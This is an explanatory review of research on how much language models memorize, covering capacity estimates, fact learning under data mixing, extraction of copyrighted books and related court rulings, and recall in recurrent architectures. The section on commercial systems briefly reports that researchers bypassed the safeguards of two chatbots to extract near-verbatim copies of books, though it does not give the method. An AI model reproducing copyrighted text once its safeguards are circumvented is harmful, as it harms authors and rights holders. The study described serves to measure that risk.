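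- Later facts overwrote earlier ones. A network trained only on company longitudes recalled 20.9 per cent of them, but after further training on the authors of books it recalled none. Developers usually mix their data more evenly than this, though a rare fact may still appear only early in training.
- General skills competed with facts. Networks memorised fewer facts when they also had to learn to classify product reviews or judge whether one sentence follows from another.

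Some redundancy was useful. When one attribute of a company helped predict another, as with its type and type code, networks learned the two more easily together than separately.

### What happens to memorization when a model can generalise

Morris and colleagues repeated their random-string experiment on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, to see what happens when the data contains patterns to learn. They cut the text into passages of 64 tokens, removed duplicates, and trained networks of several sizes on larger and larger samples.

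The amount memorised rose with the size of the dataset and then fell, whereas with random strings it had levelled off. The fall began roughly when the information in the dataset exceeded the network's estimated capacity, and at about the same point the network's predictions on unseen text began to improve. Morris and colleagues suggest that a network that can no longer store every passage separately has to save space by storing what passages have in common.

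The experiment measures only unintended memorization, so it doesn't show that the larger datasets left less information in the network. A passage counts as memorized only to the extent that the small network predicts it better than a reference model, which here was larger and had trained on much more text. Information that both models have stored, such as the capital of France, adds nothing to the total. As the dataset grows, the small network increasingly does worse than the reference, so its score falls even if its parameters store as much information as before.

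The reference model had also seen the passages in training. Anything it memorised about them would lower the score further.

The web-text results are compatible with 3.6 bits per parameter as a rough ceiling on what these networks memorise about particular passages, but they do not confirm it as a storage rate. They show that networks can memorise much less than that when they have enough text to generalise from.

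### When facts compete with web text

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* by training models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on real web text mixed with invented biographies. For the web text, they mostly used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They varied the share of training tokens that came from biographies, which they called the mixing ratio. They counted a fact as learned if the model completed a sentence with exactly the right value.

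Models with 70 million parameters were trained on 32 billion tokens, including biographies of 320,000 people. The share of facts they learned rose abruptly once biographies made up more than about a quarter of the tokens. At 25 per cent biographies, the models got 0.8 per cent of the facts right, close to the 0.4 per cent expected from guessing. They got 7.3 per cent right at 30 per cent biographies, 40.4 per cent at 40, and 58.1 per cent at 45. Model size had a similar effect. When the share of biographies was fixed, small models learned almost nothing, while models above a certain size learned most of the facts.

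Longer training made little difference. At a mixing ratio of 20 per cent, the 70-million-parameter model still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li's rate of 2 bits per parameter would give it a capacity of 140 million bits, far more than the 15 million or so contained in the attributes of 320,000 people.

Gu and colleagues explain this as a competition for capacity. A model with limited capacity reduces its average loss most by storing whatever lowers the loss most per bit. Storing one bit about a fact lowers the average loss in proportion to the fact's frequency, f. Storing one bit about the patterns in web text lowers it by an amount that shrinks as the model grows, because the model has already captured the most useful patterns. They assume that the loss on web text follows the usual power law,

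loss = C + A × M^(−α)

where M is the model's capacity and C, A and α are constants. The gain from one more bit is then proportional to M^(−α−1), and a fact is worth storing only if f is above a threshold:

f_threshold ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

Below the threshold, a model does best by using all its capacity to predict web text, even if it has room for all the facts. The clean biography experiments are a special case in which every fact is equally common and there is no other text, so nothing competes with the facts for capacity and storage grows in proportion to capacity.

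To test the formula, Gu and colleagues made some invented people much more common in the training data than others. They estimated α at 0.283 from the loss on web text, which gives a predicted exponent of 1.283. They measured an exponent of 1.152. If the measured trend continues, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer.

In another experiment, learning depended sharply on how often each fact appeared. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing from biographies of 1.28 million people at a mixing ratio of 20 per cent, reaching an accuracy of 0.4 per cent. Gu and colleagues then removed some of the people and kept the ratio the same, so that each remaining person appeared more often. Removing 37.5 per cent of the people raised accuracy to only 1.2 per cent, but removing 44 per cent raised it to 39.8 per cent.

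Repetition helped much more in Allen-Zhu and Li's junk experiments, where 1,000 exposures recovered most of the lost capacity. The kind of competing text may explain the difference. Storing random biographies that never reappear does almost nothing to improve a network's predictions, so this junk slows learning but has little lasting claim on capacity. Web text always has more patterns to learn, and storing them remains a useful alternative to storing facts. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by swapping the two kinds of text in otherwise identical runs.

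The evidence is strongest for small models. Gu and colleagues repeated the 70-million-parameter runs with three random seeds, but could not do so for every experiment. They also found abrupt transitions in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, in much shorter runs of 2 billion and 1 billion tokens respectively. The theory assumes a model that makes the best possible use of its capacity, which training may not produce. The mixing ratios don't carry over to other datasets, because they depend on how many facts share the biographies' portion of the text.

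Still, these results change how to interpret 2 bits per parameter for a model trained on the web. In Gu and colleagues' account, such a figure describes the model's total capacity, which facts share with everything else it learns. The figure is therefore an upper limit on the facts that training will store, and a model can store far less of a particular set of facts than that limit allows, even after thousands of exposures.

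### Rare facts in pretrained models

Web text contains a few very common facts and a long tail of rare ones. According to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), studies find that performance falls non-linearly as facts become rarer. If the threshold formula holds for pretrained models, larger models should also store rarer facts.

Gu and colleagues tested the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about facts of varying popularity. They used Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for frequency in the training data, and found the popularity above which each model answered 60 per cent of questions correctly. Within each family, this threshold fell roughly as a power of model size. The result supports a relation between the threshold and model size, but not an abrupt rise in recall at the threshold, because a model whose recall improved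 gradually with popularity would also cross 60 per cent somewhere.

The relation also gives only imprecise estimates of model size. Gu and colleagues fitted it to 30 models and used it to estimate the size of GPT-4, which OpenAI has not disclosed. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion parameters.

Recall of academic references follows a smoother pattern. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, from fields with millions of publications to those with fewer than 50. An automated system checked the titles, authors and other details against databases. Among 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, an S-shaped curve based only on model size and the number of publications on the topic explained 60 per cent of the variation in accuracy. In three of the four model families, ten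 times as many parameters raised accuracy by about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ten times as many publications raised it by about 0.08.

A curve can be smooth even if individual facts have abrupt thresholds. Each topic includes famous and obscure papers, and if these cross their thresholds at different model sizes, the average will rise gradually. Gu and colleagues also expect varied real data to blur the transitions. Smith and colleagues let each model choose which references to give, so the scores mostly reflect the papers it had memorized best.

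Smith and colleagues also suggest that the effect of model size is consistent with models using roughly half of their parameters for things other than facts. They base this on comparing the measured slopes with a reference value that assumes two unknown exponents equal 1. They acknowledge that the reference value is not a true upper limit, so the comparison cannot show how models divide their capacity. Their study and the PopQA test both show how recall depends on size and frequency, but neither measures bits, so neither gives a storage rate for pretrained models.

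Frequency and size also leave much unexplained. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) compared models of different sizes and designs trained on the same text. Most did about equally well on common facts but differed notably on rare ones. This resembles Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that network designs with the same capacity at 1,000 exposures can differ in capacity at 100.

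Models also learn some rare facts. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 training steps and counted how often each fact had appeared between tests. The model learned about 8 per cent of the facts that had appeared only 1 to 10 times, and forgot about 5 per cent of those that had appeared more than 1,000 times. Some of the rare facts it seemed to learn may have been good guesses. Lu and colleagues found that networks could partly predict the details of companies that were not in their training data, for example by inferring a company's longitude from a region in its name.

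## Does a low average rate mean that a particular text is not stored?

Language models store texts unevenly, as they do facts. This undermines a common argument about copyright and privacy, that because a model has far too few bits to hold its training data, it does not contain a given book, song or medical record.

VentureBeat reasoned from the 3.6-bit result that a fixed capacity spread over more examples makes a model less likely to reproduce any one of them, and it expected the research to turn up in copyright lawsuits. Carpmaels & Ransford's *Getty v Stability AI* (2026), a law firm's commentary on a British case, makes a similar argument from file size. It says that AI models train on terabytes of data but take up only gigabytes because their weights reflect statistical patterns.

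In court, the argument often relies on measured extraction rates, where extraction means getting a model to output training data. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) reports that defendants cite low average rates and call memorization a rare "bug". In *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, Carlini (2025) discusses a filing that cited one of his studies of image models. The filing counted only 109 copies or near-copies among 175 million generated images. But his team had generated 500 images for each of 350,000 training examples, so the right denominator was 350,000.

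Even a proved upper bound on capacity would not rule out that a model has stored a particular text, and the 3.6 figure is not an upper bound.

### What the average allows

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store 28.8 billion bits. Spread evenly over 15 trillion training tokens, that is about 0.002 bits per token. A book of 500,000 characters is roughly 125,000 tokens, so its equal share would be 240 bits, enough for 30 characters of uncompressed text.

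A model can use more of its capacity on some texts than on others. English prose carries very roughly 1 bit of information per character, because a good predictor can guess most letters from the ones before. At that rate, storing the whole book would take about 500,000 bits, or 0.002 per cent of the model's capacity, and a model that stored nothing else could hold more than 57,000 books of that length. Uncompressed, at 8 bits per character, the book would take 0.014 per cent.

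Capacity does rule out storing everything. Fifteen trillion tokens are about 60 trillion characters, so at 1 bit per character the model could hold at most one part in 2,000 of the text, assuming that none of it repeats. The conclusion holds without the 3.6 figure, because by the counting argument weights stored as 16-bit numbers can hold at most 128 billion bits in total, so the share can't exceed about 0.2 per cent.

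The file-size argument is therefore a good reason to think that a model does not store most of its training text word for word. But it gives almost no information about any one book, because a book is so small compared with the model's capacity. Finding out whether a model has stored a particular work requires testing for that work.

### Membership inference and the average datapoint

Morris and colleagues' privacy results are also about averages. They studied membership inference using attacks based on the model's loss, in which the attacker guesses that a text was in the training data if the model predicts it unusually well.

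Morris and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts the success of such an attack from the ratio of the model's capacity to the size of its dataset. The attack is almost always right when the dataset is small for the model, but its success falls towards chance as the dataset grows. They checked the curve on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Extrapolating it implies that modern language models train on too much data for the attack to work reliably on the average datapoint.

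This result covers only loss-based attacks, and a different attack might do better. The experimenters had also removed duplicates from the text, but a model is most likely to store text that appears many times in its training data. An attack that fails on the average passage can still succeed on a few unusual ones. As VentureBeat noted, some researchers think that highly distinctive or stylised writing may be more exposed, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that their method describes general trends.

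If a model can recite a patient's record, a low average rate of memorization does not protect that patient's privacy. Carlini, who led several of the early extraction studies, explains that he designed them to find the worst case and that they give lower bounds on memorization, but some people have treated them as estimates of the average. His team's 2020 study of GPT-2 found 600 memorized examples among the 1,800 it checked. The team had to search for each one by hand and stopped once it had made its point, but people have cited the result as 600 out of several billion.

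### Books in open-weight models

Cooper and colleagues measured how much of particular books models have memorised. They tested 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers are known to have used for training. They picked half of the books at random, and the other half included popular titles, obscure titles and books by authors who had sued Meta.

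They divided each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens and calculated the probability that the model, given the first 50 tokens, would produce exactly the next 50. A passage counted as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1 per cent. Reaching even 0.1 per cent requires an average probability of about 87 per cent per token. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall within the second half of at least one extracted passage.

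To check that the threshold did not count lucky guesses, Cooper and colleagues also tested Llama models on books published after their training ended. In one 2025 novel, no passage had a probability of even 10⁻¹³ per cent, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations. Phi 4, a model not trained on whole copyrighted books, produced only widely copied quotations from a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates.

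Coverage varied widely. The table compares *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta. Both books are in Books3, which all three models were trained on. The table uses stricter thresholds than 0.1 per cent.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, probability at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 50% |
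|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6 per cent of Books3 on average. At the 0.1 per cent threshold, however, its coverage was about 96 per cent for *Harry Potter* and effectively complete for *1984*. The low average is consistent with such cases because 0.6 per cent of nearly 200,000 books is as much text as about 1,200 whole books. At 500,000 bits each, these would take up 600 million bits, about 0.25 per cent of what a 70-billion-parameter model could store at 3.6 bits per parameter.

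Capacity also can't explain the difference between the two Llama models in the table. Llama 3.1 70B has only 8 per cent more parameters than Llama 1 65B, but its coverage of *Harry Potter* at the 1 per cent threshold is more than three times as high. Differences in training must account for most of the gap, and one of them may be how often the text occurred elsewhere in the data.

High coverage in 50-token pieces doesn't by itself mean that a model can reproduce a whole book in one go. But Cooper and colleagues got Llama 3.1 70B to generate a nearly exact copy of *Harry Potter* from only a few words of the opening line. The copy scored 0.992 on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match. They describe this as an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested.

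High coverage is stronger evidence that a book is stored than low coverage is that it isn't. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5 per cent with 50 tokens of context and nearly 80 per cent with 800. A model may therefore store much more of a book than a short prompt brings out. For some other books, coverage stayed low however much context the model received.

### Books in commercial systems

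Commercial chatbots are harder to test, because outsiders can't see the probabilities and the systems have safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. They tried to recover 13 books, mostly ones that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised to a high degree, and gave the systems no more than a short opening from each book. They counted only near-verbatim runs of at least 100 words.

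Researchers recovered 95.8 per cent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1. They had to bypass the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but not those of the other two. Claude also reproduced more than 94 per cent of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10 per cent or less, and attempts on one novel, *The Duchess War*, failed at the first step with all four systems.

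These figures don't rank the four models, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each one and mostly report the run that recovered the most text. A low figure may also reflect safeguards rather than a lack of storage. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, so we can't tell from its 4.0 per cent whether it has memorised the rest. Newer models may behave differently.

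A small percentage can also be a lot of text. Grok 3 reproduced 1.3 per cent of *A Game of Thrones*, which is about 3,700 words. GPT-4.1 reproduced none of the book by the same measure, but the passages it generated used the same characters and similar events. Ahmed and colleagues looked at only a few such passages, but these illustrate that a model can store a good deal about a book without storing its wording.

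### How much duplication explains

Developers are right that models do not memorise most works. In Cooper and colleagues' study, most of the 200 books had less than 2 per cent coverage even in Llama 3.1 70B, which memorised more than any other model they tested. The models had barely memorised most of the books by the authors suing Meta. Evidence that a model memorised *Harry Potter* doesn't support a claim that it memorised *Sandman Slim*. Cooper and colleagues conclude that claims about memorisation are poorly suited to class actions, which require the members of a group to share common issues.

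Duplication also explains much of what researchers do extract. The seven largest models all memorised the same two regions of *Beloved*, both of which contain famous quotations that appear widely online. When Carlini and his colleagues extracted training data from ChatGPT, almost all of it was boilerplate shared by many websites. Duplication probably also makes popular novels more likely to be memorised, since other people quote and copy them.

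The original argument is more defensible if it is limited to texts that appear once in the training data, with no close copies. Such a text is unlikely to be stored word for word. But how often a text occurs can't be determined from the average number of bits per token. Even for rare texts, there may be exceptions. Carlini reports that models memorised some sequences that were repeated very few times, although he adds that the data may have contained many near-identical versions. An author or patient usually can't check how many copies of a text a developer's dataset contained.

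### What courts have found

In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled on whether OpenAI's models contained the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians, had sued the company. OpenAI argued that its models do not store specific texts and only reflect statistical patterns, according to Chambers' *The historic ruling of the Regional Court in Munich*.

The court compared the original lyrics with what the models produced in response to simple prompts. According to PwC's *LG München*, it ruled out chance because the lyrics were long and complex, and concluded that the models had memorised them. According to the published headnotes to the judgment, LG München I (2025), memorisation counts as reproduction under German copyright law, and nobody has to identify a separate block of data in the model. It is enough that the work is present in the parameters, even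 if training has broken it up among them.

This reasoning avoids the mistake in the capacity argument, because the court examined the particular works. But *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, an article on the website of the law firm Kangxin, objects that the court appears to have inferred a copy from small fragments, such as a chorus of 25 words. That is shorter than the 50 tokens, or about 38 words, that researchers usually require. Whether a short match is good evidence depends on how predictable the words are, which a word count doesn't measure. The case is now before the Higher Regional Court in Munich, according to *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* on the case tracker HLC.

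On 31 July 2026, the same Munich court largely upheld a claim over musical works against the operator of an AI music generator (LG München I, 2026).

A British court seems to have reached the opposite conclusion in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, but it did not have to weigh evidence about storage because the parties had already agreed on the point. The case concerned the image generator Stable Diffusion, and the parties agreed that its weights do not store visual information from the training images (Paul, Weiss, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). The judge wrote that the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in Wiggin, 2025). Carpmaels & Ransford note that Getty has permission to appeal, but that the appeal won't address this point because Getty did not dispute it at trial.

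The same judgment contains evidence that models store some things much more than others. According to JD Supra's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK*, the judge found that early versions of Stable Diffusion, which were trained on watermarked images, often generated watermarks. A watermark contains little information and is repeated across many photographs, so a model could store it without storing any of the photographs.

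When Ahmed and colleagues wrote, American courts had decided two cases about training language models. Both found that training can be fair use, an exception to copyright, with limits. As Ahmed and colleagues point out, both judgments also noted that the plaintiffs had not brought compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their works. Neither court found that a model is too small to contain a book.

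## Do recall limits on synthetic lookup tasks predict what language models can recall?

The capacity results so far concern what a model stores in its parameters. A model also has to retain information from its input. If a contract names the tenant as Odile Marsh on page 1, the model should be able to supply "Marsh" after "Odile" on page 30, although nothing in its training connected the two names. Researchers call this associative recall and measure it with synthetic lookup tasks. In several cases where models did badly on these tasks, their memory was large enough, but they had not learned to use it during training.

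### The lookup task

The standard version is multi-query associative recall, which Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Zoology*. The model reads a list of key-value pairs followed by several of the keys, and must return the value for each key. For example, it might read

A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2

and then the queries A, C, F, E and B. The right answers are 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. The experimenter draws new pairs for every sequence, so the model can't memorise them during training.

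A synthetic test can make a model look better than it is, as well as worse. Earlier versions of the task had one query per sequence and typically fewer than 50 different tokens. Several alternatives to the transformer solved these versions perfectly but predicted real text less well than transformers did, so Arora and colleagues designed a harder task.

### Growing memory and fixed memory

In each attention layer, a transformer stores a key vector and a value vector for every token it has read. Later tokens can match against the key, and the value holds the information to pass on. To process a new token, the layer compares that token's query vector with every stored key. The layer discards nothing, so its memory and the computation for each new token both grow with the length of the text.

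A recurrent model instead keeps a state, which is a block of numbers of fixed size, and updates it after every token. The cost per token then stays the same however long the text is. Mamba, a well-known recurrent design, works this way, and so does linear attention. In the simplest form of linear attention, the state is a matrix S. When the layer reads a token with key k and value v, it computes

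S_new = S_old + k vᵀ

where k vᵀ is the table of products between the entries of k and those of v. To look up a query q, the layer computes Sᵀq. This is the same sum-of-tables memory that theorists use to study how networks store facts, except that the pairs come from the text being read. It also has the same problem, because every other stored pair interferes with the answer. Newer designs change the update. A forget gate shrinks the old contents at each step, while the delta rule corrects what the state currently returns for a key instead of just adding to it.

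The counting argument for parameters also bounds how much a fixed-size state can hold. If the text contains N pairs and each value is one of V possibilities, a model that can answer any query needs a different state for each possible list of values, so the state must have at least N log₂ V bits.

*RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* (Wen, Dang and Lyu, 2024) proves a more general limit. If a recurrent model's memory grows more slowly than the text, the model fails at associative recall once the text is long enough, even if it writes out its reasoning before it answers. A transformer of fixed size can succeed at every length if its numerical precision increases slightly as the text grows.

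In their proof, two people share the work of running the recurrent model. The first runs it on the list and sends only the final state to the second, who can then ask the model about any item. If the answers are always right, the state must contain the whole list. Written reasoning doesn't help, because it has to start from the same state. Wen and colleagues point out that their theorem limits the length of text recurrent models can recall from, which grows at most in proportion to the size of the state, but does not rule out recall altogether.

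### How far the bound is from binding

In a list of 1,000 key-value pairs with 50,000 possible values, each value takes log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, so the 1,000 values take about 15,600 bits. A state of one million 16-bit numbers has 16 million bits, about 1,000 times as many. The counting bound therefore doesn't explain why a model with such a state would fail to recall the list.

Real recurrent layers reach their limits much earlier because the stored pairs interfere with one another. In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) analyzed how a simplified one-layer Mamba performs recall. The model compresses tokens into nearly perpendicular vectors, so each wrong pair adds only a small error to the answer. These errors partly cancel, and their typical total grows with the square root of the number of pairs. From this, Koren and colleagues derive that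 the state must grow in proportion to N log V for reliable recall, and they prove that slower growth would not be enough. This is the same formula as the counting bound, with a different constant.

For linear attention, the constant comes from experiments in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026). With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, half keys and half values, the small networks recalled about S/32 pairs, where S is now the number of entries in the state. The rate stayed roughly the same when Lindqvist and Orvieto varied the number of parameters from 0.27 million to 4.4 million and kept the state size fixed. With a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, the networks recalled S/36 pairs.

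If half of each vocabulary consists of values, a correct answer carries 12 bits in the first case and 14 in the second, so both rates come to a little under 0.4 bits per state entry. At that rate, a state with a million entries could hold about 25,000 of the pairs in the example above. The counting bound would allow about a million, but 25,000 is 25 times as many as the example needs.

Lindqvist and Orvieto also tested whether the rate holds for larger states. From S/36, they predicted that one layer with the state size used in their language models, about 130,000 entries, could recall roughly 3,600 pairs. They trained single layers of that size on 16,000-token texts containing 4,096 pairs. A layer with the delta rule recalled 3,442 pairs, and one with plain linear attention recalled 3,018. The prediction was therefore about 5 per cent too high for the first layer and about 20 per cent too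 high for the second, although the state was about 30 times the size of the largest one in the small experiments.

This is good evidence that the rate also holds for larger layers trained on the lookup task itself. Lindqvist and Orvieto had to increase the number of pairs gradually during training to reach that rate.

### Does recall matter for real text?

Arora and colleagues had already shown that recall accounts for much of the difference between architectures on ordinary text. They trained 17 language models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and compared transformers with gated convolutions, which mix information between tokens using the same filters for every text. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

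To find places where recall would help, the researchers looked for pairs of neighbouring tokens that had already appeared in the same text but were rare in the training data. The second token of such a pair is easy to predict if the model remembers the first occurrence. These second tokens made up only 6.4 per cent of all tokens but accounted for 82 per cent of the average gap between gated convolutions and transformers.

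The table shows perplexities for models with about 360 million parameters. Hyena is a published gated convolution, and BaseConv is a simplified one that Arora and colleagues built for their analysis. The last three rows are for versions of BaseConv in which they added attention to three layers.

| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
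| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| BaseConv | 11.01 | 5.98 | 11.52 |
| BaseConv, attention at random tokens | 12.94 | 6.17 | 13.62 |
| BaseConv, attention at repeated tokens | 9.54 | 2.35 | 10.50 |
| BaseConv, attention at all tokens | 8.59 | 1.95 | 8.91 |

The fifth row is the most informative. Attention at random tokens did not help a model of this size, but attention only at tokens that had occurred before removed most of the gap. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the experimenters changed the model's ability to recall and its predictions improved.

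More parameters did not make up for the lack of attention. A transformer with 70 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.41 on recall tokens, compared with 3.43 for a Hyena model 20 times its size.

These results support the view that the synthetic task measures something that matters in real text, but they don't show that the weaker models had run out of memory.

### Limits that better training removed

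Arora and colleagues also found that two-layer gated convolutions could solve the lookup task only when their width was at least the sequence length. They tried four learning rates (training step sizes) for each design.

Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, repeated the task with a much finer search over learning rates, running more than 3,000 experiments. Transformers did well across a wide range of rates. Mamba and Hyena scored near zero at most rates and almost perfectly within a narrow window, which the original search could miss. With a well-chosen rate, Mamba could handle sequences much longer than its width.

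The original paper did not include Mamba, although a related blog post did. Better tuning improved recurrent models in general, but Hyena still lagged well behind transformers at small widths. Some of the measured limits therefore arose because the models were poorly trained, while others may reflect their design.

The shape of a network can mislead in the same way. When Okpekpe and Orvieto trained models to copy a string, a 12-layer Mamba with 80 million parameters scored 0 per cent. Of two larger versions with 150 million parameters each, the one with twice as many layers scored 16 per cent and the one with wider layers scored 100 per cent. An experimenter who had only added layers could easily have concluded that Mamba needs far more parameters than a transformer to copy text.

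Transformers have a similar problem. On the lookup task, a one-layer transformer scored 2 per cent at every width, whereas a one-layer Mamba scored 99 per cent. Adding a short convolution, which lets each token take in information from its neighbours, raised the transformer's score to 99 per cent.

*Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (Boesch and Wee, 2026) describes an even clearer case of a training failure that looks like a memory limit. The preprint, which is not peer reviewed, tests very small recurrent networks on two tasks. In the first, the network reads up to 32 pairs and then recalls their values. The best design, with a state of 1,024 numbers, averaged 98 per cent accuracy on 32 pairs. In the second, the network reads four pairs, then a long run of distracting tokens, then one query. A two-layer version of the same design scored 1.8 per cent, no better than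 chance, while a transformer scored 100 per cent.

The network's score on the second task was just as low with sequences of 64 tokens as with 256. If it had been gradually forgetting the pairs, it should have done better on the shorter sequences. Boesch and Wee suggest that the network never learned to ignore the distractors, because a single answer at the end of each sequence gave it too little guidance about what to store.

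To test this, they kept the network the same but varied the distance between the pairs and the query during training, so that some examples were easy. They still tested it at the full distance. All five runs with the original training had failed, but seven of the ten new runs scored above 80 per cent, and several reached 100. A network of this size can therefore do the task, so a memory limit does not explain the earlier failures.

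The size of the curriculum's effect is less certain. Boesch and Wee compare the seven successes with one success in ten runs without a curriculum, but those ten runs also had extra queries in each sequence. When both groups had the extra queries, six of ten runs succeeded with the curriculum and one of ten without it, which is suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.06).

The schedule mattered more for longer sequences. With 512 tokens, all six runs failed when the distance increased at a fixed pace, but all six succeeded when it increased only while the network was answering accurately. Someone who had tried only the fixed schedule could have mistaken 512 tokens for the limit of the network's memory.

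Boesch and Wee also changed the design while keeping the state the same size. Adding a short convolution to one recurrent network raised its recall of 32 pairs from 52 to 98 per cent. With a better learning rate, the version without the convolution reached 87 per cent, so much of the apparent difference again came from training.

### What pretrained models do with their memory

Lindqvist and Orvieto tested more directly whether the synthetic results transfer to language models. They trained a transformer and four linear-attention models, each with about 340 million parameters, on 15 billion tokens of educational web text. One of the four used Kimi Delta Attention, a 2025 design from the developers of the Kimi models that combines a forget gate with the delta rule.

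The synthetic task correctly predicted where the linear models would be weaker. On tokens that repeat a rare pair from earlier in the text, their loss was 0.17 to 0.32 bits higher than the transformer's. On all other tokens, the difference was at most about 0.06 bits in either direction. The gap on repeated pairs was largest when the earlier occurrence was at least 512 tokens back.

The synthetic task did not predict how much the pretrained models would recall. Lindqvist and Orvieto gave each model a passage of ordinary text twice in a row and measured how often the model correctly predicted the next token of the second copy. The model was given the correct earlier tokens at every step, so it could guess many tokens without remembering the passage.

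With a passage of 2,048 tokens, the transformer scored 95 per cent and a linear model using the delta rule scored 56 per cent. With 4,096 tokens, the linear model scored 50 per cent, about the same as when it had not seen the passage before. Yet a single layer with the same state size, trained only to copy, had reproduced about 3,700 of 4,096 random tokens, and the full language model has many such layers.

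After further training on copying, the same linear model scored 99.8 per cent at 4,096 tokens, so its state had already been large enough. The extra training also lowered the model's accuracy from 49 to 22 per cent on passages it had not already read.

The transformer's growing memory did not guarantee recall either. Its score fell to 33 per cent at 4,096 tokens, where the passage and its copy together were longer than any text it had trained on. After copy training, its score was perfect up to 4,096 tokens but only 3 per cent at 8,192. The linear model still scored 62 per cent at 16,384.

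Ordinary training left much of the linear models' memory unused. Lindqvist and Orvieto point out that only 1.7 per cent of the tokens in their web text were recall tokens by their definition, so better recall does little to reduce the average loss. This can't be the whole explanation, because the transformer learned to copy from the same data. They think the design of linear attention also makes recall harder to learn, for instance because it favours recent text.

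They then tried to improve recall without enlarging the state. In the last fifth of training, they repeated some sentences later in the same text and gave more weight to tokens that were easier to predict with a longer context. Averaged over the four linear models, accuracy rose by 18.5 percentage points at extracting facts from documents and by 5.2 points at answering questions about a text. Perplexity on two standard language tests also rose, by 2.0 on average, which means the models became somewhat worse at general prediction.

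With both methods used throughout training, the linear Kimi model extracted 48.9 per cent of the facts, close to the 52.1 per cent the transformer extracted with standard training. The comparison slightly favours the Kimi model, because recall-focused training helps transformers too.

Better recall of single tokens also didn't always produce complete answers. On a test that hides numbers, codes or words in a long text, the retrained Kimi model predicted 98 per cent of answer tokens correctly when given the correct earlier tokens. When it had to generate the whole answer from the standard prompt, it got only 54 per cent of answers completely right. The lookup task tests one token at a time, so it doesn't measure whether a model can produce a complete answer.

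The ranking of designs on the synthetic task also did not hold on real text. Kimi Delta Attention came last of six designs when single layers had to copy 4,096 random tokens, scoring 49 per cent while plain linear attention scored 91. But it was the strongest linear model overall on the recall tests with real text. Lindqvist and Orvieto trace the poor copying score to memory channels that kept erasing their contents. Erasing old content hurts accuracy when every token matters equally, but ordinary text contains a lot that a model can safely forget.

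### Larger models and hybrids

The recall deficit persists in larger recurrent models, but the counting bound doesn't explain it there either. Wen and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which pretrained Mamba models with about 7 billion parameters were much worse at finding entries in a phone book of about 1,000 tokens than transformers of the same size trained on the same data. Even with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, a text of that length contains at most about 18,000 bits, which fits in little more than 1,000 numbers of 16 bits each. A single layer in Lindqvist and Orvieto's much smaller models has a state of about 130,000 numbers.

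Some evidence also suggests that training can reduce the deficit at this scale. Boesch and Wee report that, in a companion paper, they converted transformers with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters into recurrent models. With a curriculum that increased the distance only after the model succeeded, all three runs in one set of experiments learned the lookup task, as did two of three at 8 billion parameters. But the successful models fell to chance when the pairs used tokens from outside the curriculum. They had learned to recall particular symbols, which is much less useful than recalling any name in a document.

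Many developers avoid the problem by building hybrids, which combine recurrent layers with some attention layers. The synthetic results suggest that a few attention layers should be enough. Arora and colleagues' experiment supports this at 360 million parameters, where a hybrid with three attention layers beat a transformer. Wen and colleagues prove that adding one transformer layer to the end of a recurrent model is enough, in principle, to remove its disadvantage on algorithmic problems if the model can also write out its reasoning.

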